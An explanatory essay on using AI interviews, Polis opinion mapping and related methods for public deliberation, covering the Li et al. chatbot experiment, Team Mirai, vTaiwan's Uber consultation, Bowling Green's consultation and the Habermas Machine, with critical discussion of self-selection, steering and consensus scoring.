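Getting a whole town into video calls is hard, but residents could do some of the thinking alone before any meeting. The jurors who considered the Bloomfield Track mostly changed their views before their formal discussion, so help at that stage might matter more than help during the discussion. A language model can interview thousands of people separately, at times that suit them.

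Large consultations often collect opinions that an interview could help people develop. In 2024 Shutaro Aoyama, a student and software developer, helped gather 30,000 opinions on urban policy in Tokyo. In *People Don't Know What They Want*, written under the name blu3mo, he recalls answers such as "Lower taxes" and "School lunches should be better". A council can do little with these answers because they leave out what people would give up for lower taxes or better lunches. Aoyama concluded that collecting a million more like them would not have helped.

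### Why thinking alone may not be enough

If the council asks people to think harder before they answer, a resident who favours the pool may just come up with more arguments for it. According to the *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in 2011, human beings evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. Someone thinking alone doesn't have to deal with the objections a neighbour would raise, so she tends to collect more reasons for what she already believes.

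People also tend to think they understand how things work until they have to explain them, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. A resident may be sure that the pool would pay for itself, then find she can't say how many swimmers would come in a wet June or what heating the water would cost. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) found that asking people to explain in detail how various policies would work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and made their attitudes more moderate. Asking them to list reasons for their opinions had neither effect.

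Only part of that result has held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the experiments with about 1,050 people. Participants again admitted they understood less than they had thought, but their views were no more moderate. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists a second failed replication from 2023, in which people who set out their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions. Asking residents how the pool would work is therefore a good way to show them what they don't know, but it is unlikely to bring opposing sides together.

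### Seven minutes with a chatbot

A chatbot that asks questions might give people some of the pushback they lack when thinking alone. Haiwen Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, which appeared in October 2026. They had 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work, study or volunteer.

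Everyone read a neutral briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, participants did one of three things, according to a random draw:

- **Chatbot:** They talked to a language model about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason.
- **Writing:** They answered the same questions in writing, alone.
- **Video:** They watched an unrelated video.

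They then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, and rated it a third time.

Li and colleagues instructed the chatbot to keep its replies to two or three sentences, take no side and never praise or criticise a view. It could ask how the policy would work step by step or raise a competing consideration, but not a string of objections, which might make people defensive. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search instead of answering.

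One participant supported the Medicaid work requirement, believing that people who receive help should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the rule would work in practice, the participant admitted to having no idea. The participant later said that health leads to wealth, and the chatbot asked how that fitted with making people work for their health care. In the group discussion, the participant still defended the principle but said the rule could hurt people too ill to work. Another participant opposed facial recognition as strongly as the scale allowed, both before and after, but went into the discussion able to say what the technology was good for.

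The main outcome was the *Discourse Quality Index*, a scheme for scoring political debate. Each message is scored on seven criteria, including how fully it justifies a claim, whether it acknowledges opposing arguments and whether it looks for common ground. A message that says "I'm against it" without giving a reason scores low. To compare the conditions, Li and colleagues report *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

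Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% we would expect if the chatbot made no difference. Writing had almost no effect compared with the video (d = 0.05).

The benefit was concentrated in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38 compared with the video and 0.30 compared with writing). The chatbot made no detectable difference in the 88 like-minded groups, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in divided groups. Discussion made the like-minded groups more extreme in all three conditions, which fits Sunstein's law of group polarization.

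The same language model conducted the interviews and scored the discussions. It had no information about which groups had used the chatbot, but it might still give higher scores to the kind of balanced argument it encourages as an interviewer. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a second Google model, which largely agreed about which groups did best (a correlation of 0.88). Human raters also scored a sample of 108 messages, and their totals had a correlation of 0.70 with the first model's. On one of the seven criteria, respect for the groups a policy affects, the correlation was only 0.05.

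The total score therefore seems usable, but the separate counts are weak evidence of how the chatbot helped. Only one of the 21 comparisons on those counts was statistically significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce. In that comparison, chatbot users appeared to justify their claims more fully than writers did.

The writing condition also gives some support to both psychological theories. Writers took slightly more extreme positions than people who had watched the video (d = 0.14), as the argumentative theory predicts. They also rated their understanding of the policy lower (d = −0.20). About 42% of writers admitted to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of chatbot users. However, those who admitted one were no better at discussing the policy.

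Chatbot users understood their opponents' reasons slightly better than other participants did. After the group discussion, that advantage was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the other participants had by then met some opponents. The benefit may not have come from reflection alone, since the chatbot could introduce arguments that users had not thought of, and its users were more likely to look up information elsewhere. Better arguments also don't guarantee that people end up closer to what they want.

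### Did the chatbot steer anyone?

People in all three conditions changed their minds by similar amounts, but chatbot users did more of it before the discussion.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change from start to finish | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

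During the discussion, video watchers moved an average of 0.70 points and chatbot users 0.55. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the experience of a discussion in advance. They also take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

The totals alone can't show that, because they measure how far people moved but not in which direction. Suppose four residents rate the bus line 4 out of 7. After one interview, two of them move up to 5 and two move down to 3. After a different interview, all four move up to 5. The average size of change is one point in both cases, but only the second interview changes the group's average rating.

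Li and colleagues also examined the direction of opinion change. Average opinion moved against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirement by about a third of a point each, and these shifts did not differ between conditions. This makes it unlikely that the chatbot pushed everyone strongly in the same direction. But it could still have pushed supporters one way and opponents the other, with the effects canceling out in the average.

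The final ratings also came after a conversation with two other people, who may have undone some of the chatbot's influence. Chatbot users moved by 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, a total of 0.97, but ended only 0.73 points from where they began, so some of them must have moved one way and then back. The same happened to a smaller extent among video watchers. The experiment is therefore less reassuring for a council that records opinions straight after the interview, without a discussion.

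Most users rated the chatbot as neutral, but people may not notice a slanted choice of questions. The result also applies only to this chatbot, with these instructions, on three policies, and a developer could quickly change the instructions.

### A manifesto and a town meeting

Aoyama helped found Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that used AI interviews to collect amendments to its manifesto. Anyone could discuss the manifesto online with a chatbot, which explained the party's current policy, asked what was missing or wrong, and helped the person turn the answer into a specific amendment. In 17 days during the 2025 campaign for Japan's upper house, people submitted 9,688 proposals and the party adopted 346. One of them was public funding to vaccinate men against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Team Mirai won eleven seats in the February 2026 general election.

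His company later built a tool to prepare people for meetings. Ota City, a shrinking manufacturing town north of Tokyo, used it with an assembly of twenty residents on childcare. The city already provided free school lunches, nappies and medical care for children, so the residents had to consider whether it was spending the money well. Before they met, each resident answered about fifteen questions on a phone. The AI based its follow-up questions on earlier answers. For example, someone who supported free lunches but worried about quality had to choose between keeping the lunches as they were and paying a small charge for better food.

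The facilitator began by showing the combined answers on a screen. According to Aoyama, people started to talk more once they could see where they agreed. When a woman said that school lunches had clearly got worse, the facilitator asked whether that was a fact or an impression. She thought about it and said it was an impression. By the end, the residents had agreed on three proposals that took the trade-offs into account.

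This is a developer's account of his own product, and there was no comparison group. Another twenty residents might have done as well without the phones, especially with such a good facilitator. Aoyama says the exchange about school lunches changed the meeting, and a human asked the decisive question in that exchange.

The interview may also have given people opinions they didn't already hold, although Aoyama says the system did not supply anyone's view. One of his sample questions suggests to the resident that her real concern may be whether making lunches free has lowered their quality. Like the mention of missed appointments in Joan's question about buses, this suggestion could create the opinion it seems to uncover.

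Aoyama's team changed the tool to address this danger. An earlier version would chat briefly with a person, say what it thought she meant and offer her a finished proposal. Users loved it, but Aoyama came to see it as "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), because the AI was choosing which of her concerns became the main point and presenting the result as if she had said it herself. The tool still asks questions and points out tensions, but it no longer drafts people's positions, so participants have to write the conclusion themselves. The team also designs the system's rules so that outsiders can inspect them.

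A resident who has to write the conclusion herself may notice that it isn't what she thinks. She still can't see which other questions the AI might have asked, a problem Aoyama says remains unsolved. Satisfaction surveys also call for caution, since people liked the version that drafted their views for them.

### From slogans to values

Aoyama's tool looks for the trade-offs people would accept. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used interviews to find the values behind people's positions. They wanted to decide how a chatbot should respond to contested questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation.

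Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion people use to make choices that is not merely a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only her wish for a place quiet enough for intimate conversation counts as a value.

If a participant began with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what the rule was meant to protect, or what the person paid attention to when following it. If that failed, it asked for a story about the person's own life or someone they admired. It then wrote a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could correct. The lists distinguish values that share a name. For example, "honesty" might mean paying attention to the limits of the evidence for one person and noticing how her words could be misunderstood for another.

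One participant started by saying that abortion was murder. In the interview, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been frightened and had thought mainly about herself. She now looked to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence" about helping users follow their religious beliefs.

She accepted this for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was about her personal values and would not guide its conversations with everyone. She repeated her condition, and it thanked her for submitting the card. The card then went into a shared collection meant to guide a chatbot's answers to other people.

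The interview did get past a slogan to something personal, which is why Klingefjord and colleagues present it as a success. But the participant was also making a claim about what is true and what other people should do, and the card left that out. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many conflicts over values are illusory, and interviews like this one will tend to support that view if the cards leave out the claims that others would dispute.

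### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues then had to decide which values should guide the chatbot in which situations. They asked participants which values were wiser instead of choosing the most popular ones, because people learn from experience and a vote would favour what most of them have learned so far. They considered value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B against something else that matters.

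GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. In one example, a parent who wants to instil discipline comes to believe that sparking a child's curiosity is a better way to reach the same sense of achievement. When a majority agreed with a story, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network, which they call a *moral graph*, contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

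They ranked the values with PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for web pages, in which each item passes on part of its score to the items it points to. Suppose one majority judges A wiser than B, and another judges C wiser than A. Give each value one point of its own and let it pass on 85% of its total, which is the usual setting:

B = 1

A = 1 + (0.85 × 1) = 1.85

C = 1 + (0.85 × 1.85) ≈ 2.57

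C comes first, although nobody compared it with B. Ranking values this way lets one that few people have thought of rise to the top. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more judgements came in, it rose to first place under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is an encouraging example of a group recognising experience, though it is only one value in one scenario.

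Participants liked the process. About 97% reached a values card, and 89% felt well represented. When participants saw their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said their value's position was fair. Three-quarters gained respect for the other participants. People who had started with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

These results show that people endorsed the outcome, but not that the judgements of wisdom were sound. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging stories designed to convince them. They acknowledge that they don't know how far a good story can sway people. Writing every story in both directions would help test this. If participants also agreed that a parent grows wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, the arrows would reflect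 how the stories were written more than the values themselves.

Participants chose cards from other scenarios as suitable for their own about as often as cards written for it (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any situation.

The graph can also contain cycles, like the one that Ann, Bill and Carol's votes produced. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle and ignored its arrows. They expect cycles when a question is about who wins and who loses, and then they suggest voting or giving different people different chatbots. A town with money for only one project would often face such a question.

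### Predicting a person's later judgements

Asking people whether an interview captured their views can't show whether it captured anything they would act on. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this more directly in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their chatbot showed people examples of an AI agent's behaviour, such as picking apples in someone else's orchard, and asked whether the behaviour was respectful. It then guessed which features of the scene mattered to them, suggested others they might have missed, and asked for their reaction. *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, includes the same system.

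Next, the system looked for a case it found hard to judge. If a language model that has read the conversation gives probability p to "respectful" and q to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|

The uncertainty score U is 0.9 when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. It falls to 0.1 when they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the system would learn little by asking. The person explained how they saw the most uncertain case, and the model used the whole conversation to predict their judgements of 50 new cases. This was tested in two small studies with 30 people in total, one about respect and the other about driverless cars. The model's accuracy was 9–12% higher than that of a version without the reflective dialogue.

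So the dialogue contained information about how people would judge. However, they judged the 50 cases after the dialogue, which could have changed their idea of respect. In that case, the model that had read the dialogue would have an advantage in predicting preferences that the dialogue had created.

### Why the result should not bind anyone

Revel and Pénigaud proposed this use of AI before Li and colleagues tested it in an experiment on which Revel is a senior author. Revel and Pénigaud hold that a good picture of public opinion has to meet two criteria. People should be able to recognise themselves in it (the *mirror criterion*), and they should have had a chance to reflect on their own views alongside conflicting ones (the *reflective criterion*). Ordinary polls meet the mirror criterion but don't give people that chance to reflect.

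Their proposed *AI reflector* is meant to meet both. A language model would first help each person think privately and in their own words, offering facts, arguments or other people's experiences where useful. It would then describe where the whole group agrees and where it cannot. Li and colleagues' experiment tested only the first step.

Revel and Pénigaud compare their proposal with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people meet over weeks or months to recommend policies. Typically only 8 to 13% of those invited agree to take part. Organisers choose the question and the experts, and confident speakers can dominate. AI reflectors could include far more people and let them raise concerns that no organiser had thought of. But unlike people who have each talked to a chatbot, the members of an assembly come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for what they propose.

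Aoyama found that an AI interviewer decides, many times in each conversation, which tension to point out and which concern to follow up. Revel and Pénigaud therefore go too far when they suggest that AI reflectors would have no gatekeepers apart from apparently obedient language models. Bias in these decisions is harder to see than an organiser's bias, which is at least visible in the agenda.

Revel and Pénigaud give three reasons for treating the results only as a guide. First, everyone can understand how votes count equally, but nobody can check whether a language model gave equal weight to thousands of statements. Second, citizens need someone to answer for a decision, and a model bears no responsibility for the reasons it gives, even though it can produce plausible ones for almost any output. Third, if people came to believe that the system knew what they wanted better than they did,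 they would have no standing to object and could not easily take back the authority they had given it.

Revel and Pénigaud accept that voting has faults too, since the same ballots can give different winners under different rules. A defender of binding results could point to this, but a losing voter can see which rule led to her loss and campaign to change it.

When the results are only advisory, those in power can pick the parts they like. Team Mirai adopted fewer than 4% of the proposals it received, and the public can't tell from that figure alone whether the rest were impractical or merely unwelcome. Revel and Pénigaud warn that leaders could use such exercises to justify what they already meant to do. A council could make this harder by publishing the residents' conclusions before its own plan and explaining wherever the two differ.

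## Mapping opinions with Polis in Taiwan and Kentucky

Polis is an open-source website from 2012. Unlike an AI interview, where the software decides what to ask next, it leaves most of the questions to the participants. They write short statements about a topic and vote on each other's, and the software works out which people tend to vote alike. Its developers say it can find common ground on divisive subjects, and governments in Taiwan, Finland, Britain and the United States have used it.

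### Statements without replies

An organiser describes the topic and adds a few "seed" statements so that the first people to arrive have something to vote on. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. She can also submit her own statements of up to 140 characters. Depending on the settings, these go to other participants immediately or after a moderator approves them.

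Polis doesn't let anyone reply to a statement. In *Polis*, the developers' own account, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain that reply threads let individuals take a conversation off topic. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes two other reasons from Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders. Megill told a conference audience that most people on social media read without writing, but almost anyone will click a button. He also wrote on the project's blog that leaving out replies produces a table, which computers are good at analysing.

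In that table, each row is a participant and each column is a statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. This invented example has gaps where a resident did not see the statement:

| | The town needs a pool | Local tax is too high | Buses should run on Sundays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −1 | |
| Bill | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | 1 | | 1 |
| Dee | | 1 | 0 |

The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. The average for the pool is (1 − 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33, so the table now credits Dee with a mild approval she never expressed. (Some newer systems predict the missing votes instead.)

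The next step is *dimension reduction*. A map of a conversation with 100 statements would need 100 dimensions, so the software uses principal component analysis to reduce them to two. This method finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each participant appears as a dot on the map, close to people who voted alike.

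Most of the values for people who cast few votes are averages, which puts these people near the centre whatever they think. The software therefore drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and multiplies everyone else's distance from the centre by √(C / Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". Grossi (2026) adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data.

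Finally, the software divides the dots into *opinion groups* by *clustering*. It picks some centre points, assigns each dot to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its dots, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates the dots best. The whole process uses only the votes, so it works in any language.

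Polis always reports at least two groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that about three-quarters of the reports showed exactly two. The live software starts each update from its previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Neither number is necessarily right, so a Polis report alone is not enough to support a headline such as "the public splits into two camps".

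### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis uses the groups to look for statements that people on every side accept. Its measure is called *group-informed consensus*. If A members of a group agree with a statement and N members vote on it, the group's share of support is roughly (1 + A) / (2 + N). The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted. The score is the product of these fractions over all the groups:

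score = (1 + A₁) / (2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂) / (2 + N₂) × …

Suppose there are two groups, of 60 and 40 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree, group of 60 | Agree, group of 40 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 59 | 16 | 75 | 60/62 × 17/42 ≈ 0.39 |
| Statement Y | 42 | 30 | 72 | 43/62 × 31/42 ≈ 0.51 |

Statement X has more supporters, but most of the smaller group does not support it, so Statement Y scores higher. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says the measure is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members unite against it.

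According to the same page, scores can vary a lot with how the groups are drawn. Suppose that votes on other statements had led the software to form two groups of 50, each containing half of the original 60 and half of the original 40. Statement X might then have 38 supporters in one group and 37 in the other, and Statement Y 36 in each. X would score 0.55 and Y 0.51, so X would win without anyone changing a vote. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable.

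### Taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers

In 2014, Taiwan's Sunflower Movement protested against a government it thought made decisions without listening. A minister then asked g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers, to help build a way of consulting the public. This became vTaiwan, which combined online discussion with meetings. One of its first subjects was Uber, which was competing with licensed taxis without following the same rules.

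In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng reconstruct the Polis stage day by day. The organisers asked whether UberX, Uber's service with private cars, needed to obey the same laws as taxi companies. A moderator seeded the conversation with statements such as "I am a Taxi driver" and "I think Uber drivers should be covered by insurance". Voting ran for a month from 15 July 2015, and 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. To reach different kinds of people, the organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements.

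The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day on. Small and colleagues describe the final two as for and against Uber. The map's main axis accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation. Moats and Tseng found that many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices and service, while many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted the company to insure passengers and follow local rules.

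Both groups supported liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation, and wanted the government to help taxis match the quality of Uber's service. The wording of statements mattered a good deal. Uber's opponents tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve.

Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that the points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August. According to Moats and Tseng, these points then entered the legislative process and led the transport ministry to revise several clauses in its regulations. It is hard to judge how much the vote contributed, because a ministry writing rules for a new kind of taxi might well have required insurance anyway.

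The dispute continued a few years later, when the ministry proposed changes to the car-rental rules under which Uber was then operating. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had not included drivers, consumers and platforms in the process. Uber had an obvious interest in saying this, but the complaint suggests that one successful consultation had not made public involvement routine.

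### What became of vTaiwan

More than 200,000 people took part in vTaiwan, and it contributed to 26 pieces of national legislation. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. The government did not have to adopt its recommendations, so legislators did not take them seriously. Noveck gives a similar example from Madrid, where residents submitted 28,000 proposals online and one became policy.

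By 2025, vTaiwan was a volunteer project without direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active contributors running events of about 50 people. They have no count of the policies they have influenced, so they look for signs such as officials mentioning their work. In March 2025 they presented Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission with the results of a consultation on AI, and their coordinator says the commission's advice on a draft AI law reflected some of those results. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted in that consultation, compared with 1,737 in the one on Uber.

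### A million votes in Bowling Green

Bowling Green is the main city of Warren County, Kentucky, which may have as many as 200,000 residents by 2050. In early 2025 the county asked people what they wanted the area to become. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* reports that voting on Polis ran from 14 February to 17 March and that residents submitted 3,940 ideas. Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, records 1,034,868 votes from 7,890 people. That is an average of 131 votes each, enough to cover only about 3% of the ideas if moderators had approved them all.

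Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then analysed the results with Sensemaker, a tool that runs on Google's language model Gemini. Gemini sorted the ideas by theme, and Sensemaker measured how much agreement each idea attracted. The report covered 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and its highlights included support for new arts venues, better roads and more public transport. Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, told the local newspaper that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive (Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*).

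Officials from the city, county and state met to review the results. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (30 April 2026) describes the consultation as part of a larger effort in which community leaders identify shared priorities and recommend projects. Planners also had to sort the votes into the categories of the area's official development plan, because a list of popular ideas does not show what to build first.

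Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-written report to lead to a better plan. These figures come from a vendor, and the second measures only expectations. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said the real test was whether the government would act on the results. The plan runs to 2050, so it will take years to find out.

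### The people who turn up

Participants in both places chose to take part, so they may differ from people who did not. This is called *self-selection*, and having more participants does not correct for it. Suppose half of a town's 12,000 adults want a bus line and half do not, but 20% of the supporters vote online and only 10% of the opponents do. The vote would be 1,200 to 600, so the bus line would appear to have two-thirds support. A random sample of 400 adults would usually come within five percentage points of the true figure.

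Gorman defended the consultation by telling the broadcaster PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting attracts 23 people, 20 of whom are unhappy about something. About 8,000 participants are better than 23 for collecting ideas, but the larger number doesn't make their percentages an estimate of what the county thinks.

Polis's defenders can also say that it isn't meant to measure how many people hold each opinion. The instructions for the Uber vote, on the page *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants that the aim was to find a variety of groups and the opinions they shared. Group-informed consensus uses the share of support within each group, so many extra Uber fans would barely change a statement's score if the groups stayed the same. This is an advantage over a simple online poll. But extra fans could also change which groups the software finds, and the score leaves out people who don't take part.

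Organisers can avoid the problem by recruiting participants at random. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, did so for "We the People", a national project inspired by the Bowling Green consultation. PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* describes a sample of around 2,500 Americans, with people from every congressional district.

### Easy agreement

Ann, Bill and Carol could all agree with "The town should have better facilities" and still be unable to choose between a pool, a library and a bus line. This is a serious worry on Polis because agreement is common there. Gelauff found that 81.7% of 21,432 statements drew more agreement than disagreement, counting only statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author.

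Polis also tends to direct attention to popular statements. Since 2018, its rule for choosing what to show next has favoured statements that are new, that help to place people on the map, or that many people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everyone opposes, other things being equal. (A bug made the order roughly random from March 2025 until July 2026.)

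Connor argues that Polis and similar tools create "illusions of consensus" because they treat votes on isolated statements as if they were the outcome of a discussion. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told Connor that his group gave up Polis after one trial. The tool had identified a consensus among statements that had no real connection to each other.

The developers accept part of this. Small and colleagues say that Polis is poor at ranking options and that its map is meant to inform later stages of a decision. Some of the agreement it finds is also specific. For example, a ministry can write "Uber drivers should be covered by insurance" into a regulation, and knowing that both sides accept it avoids an argument over it.

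Support for the Bowling Green riverfront is harder to use because residents did not have to give anything up for it. Support for the escort ships in the *Exxon Valdez* survey fell as the price rose, and support for the riverfront might well fall too if residents had to pay for it through taxes.

### Who writes the statements

Small and colleagues want Polis to move control over the agenda from organisers to participants, but it does so only partly. In Gelauff's sample, organisers typically wrote 23 statements before voting opened, and in 61% of conversations they added more later. They rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, and the software does not notify participants of the decision. Only 15.8% of participants wrote anything.

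Some moderation is necessary so that participants don't have to vote on the same idea repeatedly, but it can change what they are voting on. In the Uber consultation, several participants wrote that the company was breaking existing laws and that the government had failed to enforce them. A moderator deleted these statements, perhaps because they were too long. Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably also wrote the shorter replacement, which said that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not have to express their opinions on the matter. The replacement received more votes against it than any other statement. The originals might have done better, since they did not include the remark about citizens.

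A conventional poll gives participants even less influence, because its organisers write every question. Polis's defenders can also point out that a majority supported 84.2% of participants' statements, compared with 70.1% of the organisers' opening statements. Participants may express the public's concerns better, or organisers may just include more contentious statements on purpose. Gelauff advises organisers to decide on a moderation policy in advance, document it, and analyse the votes themselves once the conversation has closed.

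### Four minutes

A typical participant casts 28 votes in about four minutes and leaves. Only 8.5% are known to return after a break of an hour or more, although the software may count some returning visitors as new people. People who leave early miss the statements that arrive later, including any that might have changed their minds. Polis therefore mostly records opinions that people already have or form in a few seconds.

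Polis's developers hoped that showing participants the map during the vote would help them see common ground. Small and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied how the map affects people's behaviour. Moats and Tseng suspect that it can do harm by presenting a spectrum of opinion as two camps. In the Uber consultation, statements that simply praised or criticised the company became more common shortly after the software had reduced the groups to two, but this could be a coincidence. Moats and Tseng also noticed that participants got around the ban on replies by writing new statements that answered earlier ones.

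The best defence of Polis is that it was meant to be only one part of a larger process. The Uber vote led to a public meeting, and vTaiwan's consultation on AI included a workshop in December 2024 where 44 people recorded their opinions before and after a discussion. But the workshop ran independently of the online vote, so it could not show how the online voters would have changed their minds. Bowling Green also had a later stage, but it consisted of working groups of local leaders and did not give the 7,890 voters as a whole a chance to reconsider their opinions.

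### Telling a split from a scatter

After a town has collected ideas, it still needs to know how deeply people disagree about the main ones, preferably without asking them to rank everything. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) proves that the simplest method, having people compare options two at a time, can miss the most important facts.

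Two hypothetical towns are each choosing between a pool, a library and a bus line. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the residents rank the pool first, the library second and the bus last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In both towns, every pair of projects ties 50–50. But the second town is split into two camps and has an obvious compromise in the library, which nobody there ranks last.

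One more piece of information distinguishes them: which of the three projects each person likes best. In the first town, each project is the favourite of a third of residents. In the second, the pool and the bus get half each and the library gets nothing. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show how to use such answers to calculate the variance of a project's rank, a measure of how far people disagree about where it belongs. With three projects, the formula for the pool is

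variance = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 2(t − pq)

where p is the share of people who prefer the pool to the library, q is the share who prefer it to the bus, and t is the share who like it best of the three. Both p and q are one half in each town. The variance is therefore ½ + 2(⅓ − ¼) = ⅔ in the first town and ½ + 2(½ − ¼) = 1 in the second. The same calculation for the library in the second town gives zero, because everyone ranks it second.

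Asking a person to choose between two projects, and then between the winner and a third, identifies their favourite of the three. By a formula that Ouaguenouni and colleagues derive, 958 people answering these two questions would be enough to estimate the shares of people who favour each project, all to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. With ten projects there are 120 sets of three, and the same guarantee would require about 230,000 people. Asking each person to rank all three projects in a set reduces the number of people needed but makes the task harder.

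Comparing two projects at a time is enough if everyone's rankings are single-peaked along a line the organisers already know, but they rarely know it. The guarantees also assume truthful answers and a random sample, and an open website cannot provide a random sample. A council could use this method on a shortlist of three projects, but not on 3,940 ideas.

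## The Habermas Machine: AI drafting of shared statements

Polis can find agreement only on statements that somebody has already written. If one resident writes "The bus should be free" and another writes "Passengers should pay the full cost", neither statement may get much support, and they can't vote for a compromise they would both accept unless someone writes it. The *Habermas Machine*, a system of language models from Google DeepMind, writes such compromises. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

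### From private opinions to a shared text

Suppose five residents are considering whether the new bus line should be free. The procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model called the *generative model* reads all five paragraphs and writes many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, predicts how much each resident would agree with each candidate. The predictions give a ranking for every resident.
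4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the top candidates go to the residents.
5. The residents rank these candidates themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The generative model uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the system runs the predicted election again. The residents rank the results, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

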